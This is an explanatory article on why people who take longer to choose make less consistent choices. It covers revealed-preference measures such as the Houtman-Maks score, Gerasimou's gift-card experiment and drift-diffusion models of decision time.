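# What slow decisions reveal about inconsistent choices: cognitive ability, second thoughts or indecision

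## How inconsistent choices are defined and counted

Choice consistency is the degree to which a person's decisions fit a single fixed ranking of the options. Economists and psychologists measure it by offering people the same options repeatedly, in different combinations, and checking whether their choices agree. Many of these experiments also record response time, which is the time from when the options appear to when a choice is registered.

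In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) reports a gift-card experiment in which slower choosers were less consistent, and suggests three possible reasons. People with higher cognitive ability may be both quicker and more consistent. People who take longer may be prone to second thoughts, and so reverse earlier choices. Or slow choosers may have neither a stable preference nor a clear rule for deciding, so the extra time helps them little. Judging between these explanations requires some terms, mostly from revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose.

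### Rankings, reversals and cycles

A menu is the set of options in one decision, such as the sandwiches left in a shop or two lotteries on a screen. A person has a stable ranking if a single order from best to worst, possibly with ties, accounts for their choice from every menu. Someone who ranks cheese over egg over tuna chooses the cheese sandwich when there is one, and egg when only egg and tuna are left.

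Such a ranking has to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to driving, must prefer the train to driving. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* that any theory that gives each option a number for its value implies transitivity, because the order of numbers is transitive. If people really preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, their preferences would conflict with nearly all standard theories of choice.

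A choice reversal happens when a person chooses x while y is available in one decision, and y while x is available in another. A diner who takes soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday has made one. The two menus need not match. Ordering the fish from a card with fish, steak and pasta, and then the steak on a night when the pasta has run out, is also a reversal, since fish and steak were on offer both times. Economists rule out reversals with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, write C(A) for what a person chooses from menu A, and the axiom then reads: if p is in C(A), q is in A but not in C(A), and q is in C(B), then p is not in B. In plain words, a person who has passed over q for p may choose q only where p is missing. (The similar-sounding "preference reversal" is something else, the laboratory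 finding that people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.)

A choice cycle consists of choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a. For example, a commuter might choose the train over the bus, the bus over the car, and the car over the train. Any two of these choices fit a strict ranking, but all three together do not. An experimenter can therefore detect a cycle by showing each of the three pairs once, but must show the same pair at least twice to detect a reversal.

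### The Houtman-Maks score

Most experiments collect dozens of choices per person, and the conflicts among them overlap. Counting the cycles is the obvious way to measure inconsistency, but it can be badly misleading because a single odd choice can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine options numbered 0 to 101 and a person who always prefers the larger number, with one exception. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If the person instead prefers 0 to 101, there are 100 cycles, because each number in between forms a cycle with 0 and 101.

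The Houtman-Maks score is the smallest number of a person's choices that an analyst must drop for the rest to fit one stable ranking. A higher score means less consistency. Both of the people just described have a score of 1. According to Heufer and Hjertstrand, Houtman and Maks originally proposed counting the largest number of choices that do fit together, so readers may need to check which version a paper reports.

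Take four choices over three options, with no ties allowed:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

The choices from the three pairs form a cycle. There is also a reversal, because the person chooses c over a from the pair but a from the full menu, where c is still available. Dropping the choice of c from {a, c} removes both problems and leaves the ranking a, b, c, so the score is 1. No other single deletion removes both, because dropping the choice from {a, b} or {b, c} leaves the reversal, and dropping the choice from the full menu leaves the cycle.

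In this example, the calculation also identifies the inconsistent choice, but often it cannot. If the person had seen only the three pairs, dropping any one choice would have broken the cycle, and each deletion would have left a different ranking. The score would still be 1, but we could not tell which choice was inconsistent. The score also does not depend on how bad a choice was. Choosing a sandwich the person likes slightly less than the alternative adds as much to the score as choosing one the person hates.

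### What random choice looks like

In the worked case, 1 is the worst possible score. The four menus allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations of choices. Six of them fit a ranking perfectly, one for each way of ordering three options, and the other 18 all have a score of exactly 1. Someone choosing at random would get a perfect score of 0 one time in four. A raw score therefore means little without a comparison to the scores random choice would produce on the same menus.

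Cycles need the same benchmark. Three pairs give eight possible patterns of choice, and two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, so a person who tosses a coin at every pair produces a cycle one time in four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, give the general formula for three independent comparisons:

P(cycle) = P(a over b) × P(b over c) × P(c over a) + P(a over c) × P(c over b) × P(b over a)

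If every probability is one half, this comes to 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. For a person who ranks a over b over c but errs with probability e on each pair, the formula gives e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e), which simplifies to e(1 − e). A 10 percent error rate therefore produces a cycle 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for someone who chooses by coin flip. One set of three options is not enough to tell these two people apart.

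Rubinstein and Segal consider a person with no fixed ranking of lotteries, who compares two by drawing one imagined outcome from each and choosing the lottery with the higher outcome. This person's chance of a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30 percent, and can be far lower. They conclude that a small number of cycles is weak evidence that people have stable preferences and make occasional mistakes.

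More menus make it much easier to distinguish inconsistent choosers from random ones. In the gift-card experiment, which had 50 menus, the people who had to choose from every menu had an average Houtman-Maks score of about 11, while none of Gerasimou's simulated random choosers scored below 25. Those people were clearly not choosing at random, though most were some way from perfect consistency.

### What can lie behind a reversal

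Suppose someone picks job x over job y one day and y over x the next. The person may be indifferent, judging the two jobs equally good. The person's preferences may instead be incomplete. For example, if one job is close to ageing parents and the other is better paid but abroad, the person may judge neither job better without judging them equally good. Or the person may firmly prefer x and have made a random error on the second day, by misreading the offer or ticking the wrong box.

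Someone who chooses in error ends up with the worse job, while someone who is indifferent loses nothing with either choice. Gerasimou adds that a policymaker choosing on behalf of others has no reason to wait if people are indifferent, but if they cannot rank the options, it may make sense to delay and give them more information.

The usual experiment records all of this as the same click. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the standard format, in which people must pick exactly one of two options, does not let them express indifference or a lack of preference. Experimenters can do better by letting people select several options or defer for a small cost, but most data on consistency come from forced choices.

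Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, warned that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably "make indifference all-pervasive" in practice. A person who ranks all options equally may choose any of them, so if an analyst allows unlimited ties, any record of single choices fits a ranking and every Houtman-Maks score falls to zero. Davidson and Marschak preferred to define indifference as choosing each option half the time. This definition is stricter, but someone who has no ranking and picks arbitrarily might also meet it.

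Dohmen and Gerasimou used a stricter test of how much inconsistency indifference can explain. They showed 308 people 15 menus of money lotteries, five times each, and looked for the ranking, with or without ties, that best matched each person's choices. About a quarter of the participants were consistent through all 75 decisions, and about half of those had at least one tie in their ranking, so some apparent wavering is harmless. But roughly three quarters were inconsistent at least once even with ties allowed, and indifference cannot fully explain their choices.

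Preferences can also shift with circumstances. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who meets an adviser three times a week and offers two meeting places each time. Over 30 offers of each pair, the adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These totals form a cycle only because they combine choices from different days. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so every choice follows a transitive rule.

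Repeating the whole set of choices is one way to test whether a cycle is more than noise. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) uses data in which 100 people twice made all three pairwise choices among three gambles. For one set of gambles, 26 people made one particular cycle of choices both times. Someone choosing at random would do so one time in 64, so chance alone would produce one or two such people in a hundred. Birnbaum estimated that about half the participants truly had that cyclical preference, although the statistical model fitted that set of gambles poorly. Across all 11 sets, the estimate averaged 18 percent. Real cycles therefore seem to exist, but Butler and Pogrebna built the gambles to provoke them, so these estimates don't show how common cycles are in ordinary decisions.

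### Slow people and slow decisions

A response time includes the time a person spends deliberating, reading the options, working out what they offer, and moving a hand to the mouse. The parts other than deliberation can shrink as people get used to a task. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people decided significantly faster at the end than at the beginning, although the menus were the same and they had received no feedback or new information. They presumably spent some of the time on the first showing getting to know the lotteries, though some may also have been faster later because they remembered their earlier answers. A slow reader will respond slowly to every menu, even if their preferences are clear.

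This is one reason to separate two comparisons that are easy to run together. A between-person comparison sets slow people against fast people. A within-person comparison sets one person's slow choices against the same person's fast ones. The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine that Ana and Ben each see 40 pairs of options twice, and an experimenter splits each person's pairs into a faster and a slower half by the time taken on the first showing:

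| | Faster half: average time | Faster half: choices reversed | Slower half: average time | Slower half: choices reversed | All 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 seconds | 3 of 20 | 4 seconds | 1 of 20 | 3 seconds, 10% reversed |
| Ben | 8 seconds | 10 of 20 | 12 seconds | 6 of 20 | 10 seconds, 40% reversed |

Ben is slower and much less consistent than Ana, so slowness goes with inconsistency when we compare the two. Yet each of them reverses fewer of the slow choices than of the fast ones, so on these figures it would be poor advice to tell Ben to decide faster. Pooling all 80 pairs would hide the pattern within each person, because most of the slow choices are Ben's, and he reverses many choices at any speed.

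The opposite is just as possible. If everyone has the same number of difficult pairs, is slow on those pairs and often reverses them, the within-person link will be strong while people's averages barely differ. An experimenter who keeps only each person's average response time and Houtman-Maks score can make only the between-person comparison. The within-person comparison requires a response time for every choice and a way to tell which choices the person reversed.

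## The finding that slower people choose less consistently

The link in the gift-card experiment comes from comparing participants with one another. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, an earlier version of the paper on weak and incomplete preferences, Gerasimou (2021) calculated each participant's average response time and Houtman-Maks score, then checked whether participants with higher average response times also had higher scores.

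### How the experiment worked

Gerasimou ran the experiment at the University of St Andrews in January 2020 and September 2021. Three of the 141 participants ticked every option on every menu, which gives no information about their preferences, so Gerasimou analysed only the other 138.

The options were six prizes, each a pair of £10 gift cards. The cards were for two supermarkets, two coffee shops, a bookshop and a group of restaurants, and each card appeared in two of the six prizes. Gerasimou thought pairing the cards might make some decisions fairly hard. Someone who likes both coffee and eating out, for example, cannot easily compare coffee and books with groceries and a restaurant meal.

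Six prizes form 15 menus of two, 20 menus of three and 15 menus of four. Each participant saw all 50 menus once, in random order, and could not go back. Because no menu was repeated, every reversal or cycle in the data comes from comparing choices from different menus.

Participants could tick more than one prize, which let them report a tie. Each started with £2.40. At the end, a random draw picked one of the 50 menus, and the participant saw a reminder of what they had ticked there. If they had ticked some of the prizes but not all, they chose any prize from that menu to take home. They kept the £2.40 if they had ticked that prize, and only £1.20 if they had not. If they had ticked every prize, they got one of them at random and kept the £2.40. Participants could therefore lose money only by changing their mind about that one menu, not by contradicting themselves across menus.

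Nobody could leave in the first 50 minutes, so participants had little reason to rush, but most were still quick. The response times in the paper average about 8 seconds per menu, or less than seven minutes for all 50. A "slow" chooser in this experiment took only a few seconds longer per menu, which is very different from struggling with a decision for days.

### How strong the link is

The Houtman-Maks scores ranged from 0 to 28, with a median of 10.5 and a mean of 10.81, or about 22 percent of the 50 choices. Only five of the 138 people were perfectly consistent, but 100 scored 15 or less, far below the lowest score of 25 among Gerasimou's 10,000 simulated random choosers.

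The Spearman correlation between the Houtman-Maks score and average response time was 0.41 (p below 0.001). It measures how closely the ranking of people by score matches their ranking by response time, from −1 when the rankings are exactly opposite to 1 when they are identical. A higher score means less consistency, so Gerasimou also describes the result as a negative correlation between response time and consistency.

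A correlation of 0.41 is moderate. If we picked two participants at random, the slower one would be less consistent about 64 times in 100, assuming both measures roughly follow a bell curve. Many people were therefore slow but consistent, or fast but inconsistent.

The finding has always been a side result. Gerasimou first circulated the paper in November 2021, and the October 2022 version is titled *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*. A later draft adds a second group of participants and keeps the discussion of why slow people are less consistent. According to the University of Glasgow's staff page *Professor Georgios Gerasimou*, the current version appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2026 as "Eliciting and distinguishing between weak and incomplete preferences". The summary that Gerasimou deposited with the data and code in May 2026 is about telling indifference from indecisiveness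 and does not mention response times.

### Three explanations

Gerasimou does not choose between cognitive ability, second thoughts and indecision as explanations for the link. If ability explains it, people are both slower and less consistent because they find it hard to read the menus and compare the prizes, and slowness does not itself cause inconsistency. The experiment did not measure ability, but Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) did in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, which used lotteries.

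Someone prone to second thoughts picks the groceries, wonders whether coffee would be better, and switches. This slows the choice within a menu and also produces reversals across menus, because the person may resolve the same doubt differently when the two prizes come up again.

An indecisive person has no stable preference among the prizes and no clear rule for choosing, such as "always take the groceries". Second-guessing is easy to confuse with indecision because both involve wavering, but a second-guesser reaches an answer before abandoning it.

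Gerasimou also found that people who ticked more prizes were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.34 between the average number ticked and the Houtman-Maks score. Gerasimou thinks this fits indecision. Participants had to choose something from every menu, so those who would rather have put off a hard decision may have ticked several prizes instead.

### Whether the tick boxes could produce the link

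Ticking several boxes takes longer, and it also creates more chances for reversals. The boxes could therefore make some people look both slow and inconsistent for reasons that have little to do with how they decide. These are the average response times, in seconds:

| Prizes on the menu | One ticked | Two ticked | Three ticked | Four ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.82 | 7.56 | – | – |
| Three | 7.31 | 8.44 | 8.88 | – |
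| Four | 8.27 | 10.06 | 11.25 | 13.13 |

Gerasimou points out that people may have been quicker when they ticked one prize because the decision was easy or because they had only one box to click. At these averages, someone who always ticked one prize would take about 7.2 seconds per menu, compared with about 8.7 seconds for someone who always ticked two.

The effect on consistency can be much larger. The Houtman-Maks score treats all the prizes a person ticks as tied for best, and all the others on the menu as worse. Suppose a person has a firm ranking of the six prizes, and ticks the better prize on menus of two and the best two on menus of three or four. Their ranking never changes, but ticking the first and second prizes together on one menu, and only the first on another, counts as a contradiction. Over the 50 menus, their score is 20, nearly twice the average in the experiment. If they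 had ticked only their favourite on each menu, it would have been 0.

The payment rules gave people no reason to avoid this. On a menu of three, someone can tick the runner-up as well as the favourite without losing money, because they can still take the favourite at the end and keep the £2.40. The rules do discourage people from ticking inferior prizes, as Gerasimou argues, but only when someone ticks the whole menu and leaves the outcome to chance.

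Many people do seem to have ticked prizes that were not tied. Suppose everyone had used the boxes only to report ties:

- People ticked both prizes on 16.2 percent of the menus of two, so 16.2 percent of pairs would be ties.
- A menu of three contains three pairs, and every pair appears on equally many of these menus. The average menu of three would therefore contain 3 × 0.162 = 0.49 tied pairs.
- People ticked all three prizes on 6.6 percent of the menus of three. Each of those menus contains three tied pairs, which accounts for 0.20 of the 0.49.
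- The remaining 0.29 means that exactly two prizes could be tied on at most 29 percent of the menus of three.

People ticked exactly two prizes on 47 percent of these menus. Some may have been keeping their options open on the larger menus, and others may have ticked just one of two tied prizes on the smaller ones, since neither habit would have left them worse off. In both cases, the Houtman-Maks score measures inconsistency in how people used the boxes, even if their preferences were stable.

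Still, the number of ticks cannot account for the whole link between slowness and inconsistency. The standard way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two things go together once a third is held fixed. If T is average response time, S is the Houtman-Maks score and N is the average number of prizes ticked, the formula is:

r(T, S given N) = [r(T, S) − r(T, N) × r(N, S)] / √([1 − r(T, N)²] × [1 − r(N, S)²])

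The correlation r(T, S) is 0.41 and r(N, S) is 0.34. If r(T, N) is 0.5, the partial correlation between T and S, controlling for N, is 0.29, and no value of r(T, N) brings it below 0.24. So the link is weaker but remains, provided the average number of ticks is a good measure of how people used the boxes. It may not be, because two people can tick the same number of prizes on average while one follows a steady policy and the other changes policy from menu to menu.

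In later drafts, Gerasimou scores the choices more leniently, using Jaccard similarity. This compares the prizes a person ticked with those the best-fitting ranking puts on top, and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. Someone who ticks two prizes when the ranking puts only one of them on top loses half a point, instead of the whole point they lose under the original score. With this change, the correlation between ticks and inconsistency falls from 0.34 to 0.19. Much of the original correlation therefore seems to come from the strict scoring, so it supports the indecision explanation less strongly than it first appears to.

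### Other signs of indecision

Better evidence comes from the second group, 135 people who took part in September 2019. They saw the same menus but could also select "I'm not choosing now", which cost them 30p if the random draw picked that menu. Slower people were again less consistent. The 69 people who deferred at least once had an average Houtman-Maks score of 6.83, compared with 11.38 for those who never deferred.

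Part of this gap is automatic, because people cannot contradict themselves on a menu where they defer. Those who deferred did so on about seven menus on average. If they had deferred at random, we would expect a score of 11.38 to fall by only about 1.7. The rest of the gap may arise because people deferred on the menus where they would otherwise have been inconsistent, as the indecision explanation implies. But people decided for themselves whether to defer, so those who did may just have been more careful.

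The group as a whole was also more consistent than the 138 people who had to choose. Its median score was 6, compared with 10.5 for those who had to choose, and 13 percent of its members were perfectly consistent, compared with 4 percent. This comparison does not depend on who decided to defer, but the two groups took part at different times and may have differed in other ways.

Hesitation also seems to take time even when it involves no extra ticks. On menus of four, people took 12.7 seconds on average to defer and 9.0 seconds to tick a single prize, though both need only one selection. Some of the difference may come from scrolling, since the option to defer was at the bottom of the list. On menus of two, where there was less to read and scroll past, the times were almost the same (6.2 and 6.0 seconds).

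Gerasimou also looked for the model that best described each person, using the more lenient score. Among the 138 people who had to choose, 61 came within five points of a complete ranking, and 16 came within five points of a stable but incomplete one. The other 61 fitted neither closely. Of these, 12 seemed to favour prizes near the top of the list, and three ticked whole menus unusually often. The remaining 46, a third of the group, may have had neither a stable preference nor a clear rule. But someone who firmly ranks the prizes and ticks the best two would probably be among them too, so the true number is probably lower.

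Some of the indecision may also have been temporary. For 14 people, an incomplete ranking fitted their choices best over the first 25 menus and a complete one over the last 25. Gerasimou suggests that they may have learned what they preferred as they chose.

### What each explanation predicts

A single correlation between people's averages cannot separate the three explanations, but they make different predictions about other tests.

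The most direct way to test whether cognitive ability explains why slower people choose less consistently is to measure their ability. If ability is the cause, slow and fast people with the same test score should be about equally consistent. If the cause is second thoughts or indecision, the slower people should still be less consistent than faster people with the same score.

Repeating the same menus shows which choices people reverse and when. Someone who makes mistakes because the task is hard should make them on all sorts of menus, and make fewer as the task becomes familiar. Someone who second-guesses themselves should keep changing earlier answers for as long as the menus are repeated. An indecisive person should waver mainly on menus where they have not yet formed a preference, and stop once they form one.

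The option to defer should help indecisive people most. They can skip the menus where they cannot decide, and their remaining choices should be fairly consistent. People who make mistakes often do not notice them, so they have little reason to defer on the menus where they would go wrong. Second-guessers may also defer, but they should still reverse some of the choices they make.

Making people deliberate for longer should help distinguish second thoughts from low cognitive ability and indecision. More time should make second-guessers less consistent, because it gives them more opportunity to abandon a good answer. It should help people who find the task difficult, if it has any effect. It should make little difference to indecisive people, because a lack of time isn't what makes them inconsistent.

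The within-person comparison is less decisive. A person's ability hardly changes during a session, so it cannot by itself explain why their slow choices are more or less consistent than their fast ones. Second thoughts and indecision both imply that people reverse their slow choices more often, but people might also do this if they just slow down when two options are close in value.

| Test | Lower cognitive ability | Second thoughts | Indecision |
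|---|---|---|---|
| Compare people with equal ability scores | The link shrinks or disappears | The link remains | The link remains |
| Repeat the same menus | Reversals occur on all sorts of menus and become rarer with practice | People keep overturning earlier answers | Reversals cluster on unresolved menus until a preference forms |
| Let people defer | Little change in consistency | Some people defer, but reversals continue | People defer on unresolved menus and choose more consistently on the rest |
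| Make people deliberate longer | Consistency improves or stays the same | Consistency falls | Little change |
| Compare one person's slow and fast choices | No clear prediction | More reversals among slow choices | More reversals among slow choices |

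## Why close decisions take longer and are reversed more often

People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value, and they are less likely to make the same choice twice. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces both patterns to early experiments in which people judged which of two sounds was louder or which of two lights was brighter. Later researchers found the same patterns in choices between colours and between gambles. The slowing is odd from an economic point of view, because people spend the most time on the choices where a mistake matters least.

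Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, paid 113 people to pick the longer of two lines. The longer line was always 240 pixels. When the other line was one pixel shorter, people picked the longer one 49.7 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They picked it 69 percent of the time when the difference was 5 pixels, 88 percent at 13 pixels and 99 percent at 30.

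Preferences can't be measured directly, but an analyst can estimate from someone's other choices which offers they would find equally good. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) did this in *Revealed strength of preference* for choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money. In every dataset, people were slowest on average when they were close to indifferent between the options.

### How the drift-diffusion model works

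The drift-diffusion model explains both patterns with a single process. It assumes that someone choosing between two options gathers evidence a little at a time, keeps a running total, and stops when the total favours one option strongly enough:

1. The total starts at zero, which favours neither option.
2. In each short interval dt, the total changes by v × dt, plus a random amount with mean zero and variance s² × dt.
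3. If the total reaches +a, the person chooses the better option. If it reaches −a first, they choose the worse one.
4. The response time is the time taken to reach a threshold, plus the time spent reading and clicking.

The drift rate v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better option. Konovalov and Krajbich make it proportional to the difference in value, so it reflects strength of preference. The noise s covers random influences on the total evidence, such as which memories of the two restaurants come to mind. The threshold a is the amount of evidence the person wants before choosing.

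Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for the results. The probability of choosing the better option is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

The mean decision time, without the reading and clicking, is:

T = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1 for large values.

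Suppose a and s are both 1. With a weak preference, v = 0.2, the person chooses the better option with probability 0.60 and takes 0.99 units of time on average. With a strong preference, v = 2, the probability is 0.98 and the average time is 0.48. In one unit of time, the weak drift adds only 0.2 to the total, while the noise typically moves it by about 1 in either direction. The strong drift adds 2 in the same time, which is usually enough to outweigh the noise.

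If the person sees the same pair twice and doesn't remember the first answer, the chance that they reverse their choice is 2P(1 − P), the probability of picking each option once. This is 0.48 for the weak preference and 0.04 for the strong one. The weak preference therefore produces almost as many reversals as tossing a coin, even though the person prefers one of the options.

Choice cycles are also more likely when the options are close in value. If three options are evenly spaced, with a drift of 0.2 between neighbours and 0.4 between the best and the worst, the formula for three independent comparisons gives a 22 percent chance of a cycle, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. With drifts of 2 and 4, the chance is below 0.1 percent.

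### What each parameter changes

The table starts from a person with v, a and s all equal to 1, and changes one or two parameters at a time:

| Person | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Lower drift (v = 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Higher threshold (a = 2) | 0.98 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| More noise (s = 2) | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
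| No drift (v = 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No drift, higher threshold (v = 0, a = 2) | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

Lower drift makes a person slower and less consistent. A higher threshold also makes them slower, but more consistent, because random variation is less likely to push the total to the wrong side.

More noise makes people faster if their threshold stays the same, because larger random pushes reach it sooner, and often on the wrong side. To be as consistent as at the starting point, someone with s = 2 would have to raise their threshold to 4, and would then take about 3.05 units of time, four times as long.

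Researchers cannot estimate noise separately when they fit the model to data, because multiplying v, a and s by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times. They therefore have to fix one of the three. According to *Semantic influences on object detection*, they typically set s to 1 and interpret the drift rate as a signal-to-noise ratio. The noisy person in the table would then appear to have half the drift and half the threshold.

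Time spent reading and clicking lengthens the response time in this model but has no effect on consistency.

### Matching the parameters to the three explanations

The gift-card experiment did not estimate drift rates or thresholds, and the simple model covers only choices between two options. Matching the model's parameters to lower cognitive ability, second thoughts and indecision is therefore an interpretation, not an experimental finding.

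Lower cognitive ability most naturally means lower drift. Someone who struggles to work out what two options are worth gets poorer evidence, even if they would strongly prefer one of them once they understood it. But a weak preference also lowers drift. Suppose the drift rate is a person's skill at comparing options multiplied by the difference in value they place on them. Someone with a skill of 0.5 and a difference of 1 has a drift of 0.5, and so does someone with a skill of 1 and a difference of 0.5. Both choose the better option 73 percent of the time, take 0.92 units of time on average, and have a 39 percent chance of a reversal. Showing them that pair repeatedly would therefore not tell us who is less skilled and who has the weaker preference.

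Showing people other pairs of options might show whether their low drift, the slow build-up of evidence towards one option, comes from poor skill or a weak preference. Poor skill should lower drift in all their choices, including tasks with a right answer, such as judging which of two lines is longer, while a weak preference should lower it only for the options concerned.

Indecision corresponds to a drift of zero. Noise alone then moves the total to one of the thresholds, which takes a²/s² on average. Doubling the threshold quadruples this mean time without making choices any more consistent. An indecisive person who keeps thinking in the hope that an answer will emerge would therefore be very slow and still choose at random. Thinking longer is also a poor use of time when drift is merely close to zero. At v = 0.2, doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 raises the mean time from 0.99 to 3.80,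 but only lowers the chance of a reversal from 0.48 to 0.43.

Zero drift could reflect either indifference or incomplete preferences, because both would produce the same choices and times.

Indecision also involves lacking a clear rule, and the model can represent a simple rule as a head start. Suppose the drift is zero but the person's rule favours groceries, so the total starts at x₀ instead of zero. Srivastava and colleagues' formulas give a probability of (a + x₀)/2a for choosing groceries and a mean time of (a² − x₀²)/s². With a = s = 1 and a head start of 0.9, the person chooses groceries 95 percent of the time, takes 0.19 units of time on average, and has about a 10 percent chance of a reversal. A person without a preference can therefore be quick and consistent if they have a rule.

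Second thoughts are harder to fit into the simple model. A higher threshold would explain why a second-guesser keeps deliberating when others would stop, but it would also make choices more consistent whenever there is any drift. Second thoughts can make choices less consistent only if they add something that the model leaves out. For example, the person might reach a threshold and then, one time in ten, switch to the other option for no good reason. With a = 2 and v = s = 1, this would raise the chance of a reversal from 0.04 to 0.20, and the extra doubting would also take time.

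The finding that slower people are less consistent rules out the possibility that people differ only in their thresholds, because then the slower ones would be more consistent. This does happen in some settings. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, cite research on cognitive reflection tasks, where people who answer faster are more likely to be wrong. They suggest that impulsive people may be much less willing to spend time, and so settle for less evidence. In the gift-card experiment, something else must have outweighed any such differences in caution. Harmful second thoughts or differences in drift could have done this.

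### Whether abler people have higher drift rates

Several studies have estimated people's drift rates and compared them with their ability-test scores. Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020) found in *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence* that drift rates were related to intelligence both in general and within particular kinds of task. Their study covered 125 people and 18 response-time tasks, according to Heidelberg University's *New Paper accepted in the Journal of Experimental Psychology* (2020). *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* combined drift rates from five tasks into one factor, which correlated with every other ability factor it measured.

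Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is less clearly linked to thresholds than to drift rate. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed* reports that age differences explained at least part of its correlation with thresholds but did not explain its correlation with drift rate. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the correlation with thresholds exists.

Speed alone would not make anyone's choices more consistent, though psychologists often call the drift rate "processing speed". If a person's whole decision process ran at half speed, they would take twice as long and make exactly the same choices. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) separated speed from efficiency in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*. They used a related model in which evidence for each answer builds up in its own counter, and the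 first counter to reach its threshold determines the choice. Speed is the average rate of the two counters, and efficiency is how much faster the counter for the right answer fills than the counter for the wrong one.

The data came from about 1,070 adults and more than 9,000 children aged 9 or 10. They judged whether each picture matched a target or, in a harder version of the task, the picture shown two steps earlier. Efficiency in the harder version explained about 20 percent of the variation in overall cognitive scores in both groups, compared with 5 percent among adults and 15 percent among children in the easier version. Speed explained less than 1 percent in every case. The drift rate correlated above 0.8 with efficiency on these tasks, so it seems to measure mainly how well people pick out relevant information.

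This supports the first half of the ability explanation, that more able people tend to have higher drift rates. But these tasks have right answers, and a person who is good at matching pictures may be no better than others at working out whether they would rather have coffee or books. Even at its strongest, the link explains only about a fifth of the variation in cognitive scores.

### When people give up on hard decisions

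The model so far keeps the threshold the same however hard the decision is. This makes sense if people cannot tell in advance how hard a decision will be. If they can, they may decide that a very hard one isn't worth much thought. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) analyses a person who knows the ratio of drift to noise, loses utility with each unit of time spent deciding, and sets the best threshold for each problem. Mean decision time then rises with difficulty at first, but falls once the problem is hard enough.

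Suppose the right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth nothing, each unit of time costs 0.1, and s = 1. The best thresholds give these results:

| Problem | Chance of choosing correctly | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (v = 4) | above 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Moderate (v = 1) | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Very hard (v = 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

A quick decision can therefore mean that the answer was obvious or that the person gave up. Accuracy still falls steadily as problems get harder, so consistency does too.

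This complicates the link between ability and speed. In Gonçalves's model, more able people find mental effort less burdensome. They always choose better, but they are faster only on simple problems. They are slower on very complex ones because they still have something to gain from thinking. Doubling a person's drift in the example above has the same effect. The mean time falls from 0.52 to 0.18 on a problem where the drift would have been 2, but rises from 0.25 to 0.87 on one where it would have been 0.2.

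Low ability therefore makes people both slow and inconsistent only if they can manage the decisions, or if they keep trying when they can't. Most people can probably manage a choice between gift cards, but they may not be able to manage one between complicated insurance plans.

Gonçalves suggests measuring difficulty with money instead of time. An experimenter could add one cent to the reward for choosing a particular option and see how much more often people choose it. The extra cent should change more choices in harder problems, where people are less sure which option is better.

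### Whether slow choices are worse when the problem stays the same

Hard pairs produce slow choices and many reversals, but in the simplest model, a slow choice between the same two options is exactly as reliable as a fast one. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that accuracy is the same at every response time if and only if the threshold is constant.

The reason is a symmetry between right and wrong choices. Every path that the running total might follow to the upper threshold has a mirror image that reaches the lower threshold at the same moment. The mirror image runs against the drift, so it is less likely by a factor of exp(−2va/s²), which does not depend on how long the path took. With v, a and s all equal to 1, right choices outnumber wrong ones by about 7.4 to 1 among both fast and slow choices. Right and wrong choices therefore take equally long on average, and the person is no more likely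 to reverse a slow choice than a fast one.

Mistakes can still look slower than correct choices when an analyst pools easy and hard pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a drift of 0.2 and half have a drift of 2, with a = s = 1. Within each half, mistakes and correct choices are equally fast. But nearly all the mistakes come from the hard pairs, where decisions take longer. Across all the pairs, mistakes take an average of 0.97 units of time and correct choices take 0.67. The same effect can arise with a single pair if the drift varies from one showing to the next, perhaps because the person is sometimes hungrier or more tired.

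Fudenberg and colleagues show how slow mistakes can also arise on a single problem with steady drift. The constant threshold is best for someone who knows how far apart the options are but not which is better. For example, someone might be told that one of two sealed envelopes contains exactly £5 more than the other, and then get a stream of unreliable hints about which. If the hints are still evenly balanced after a long time, that is bad luck, because the £5 difference must be there, so it is worth continuing as if from the beginning.

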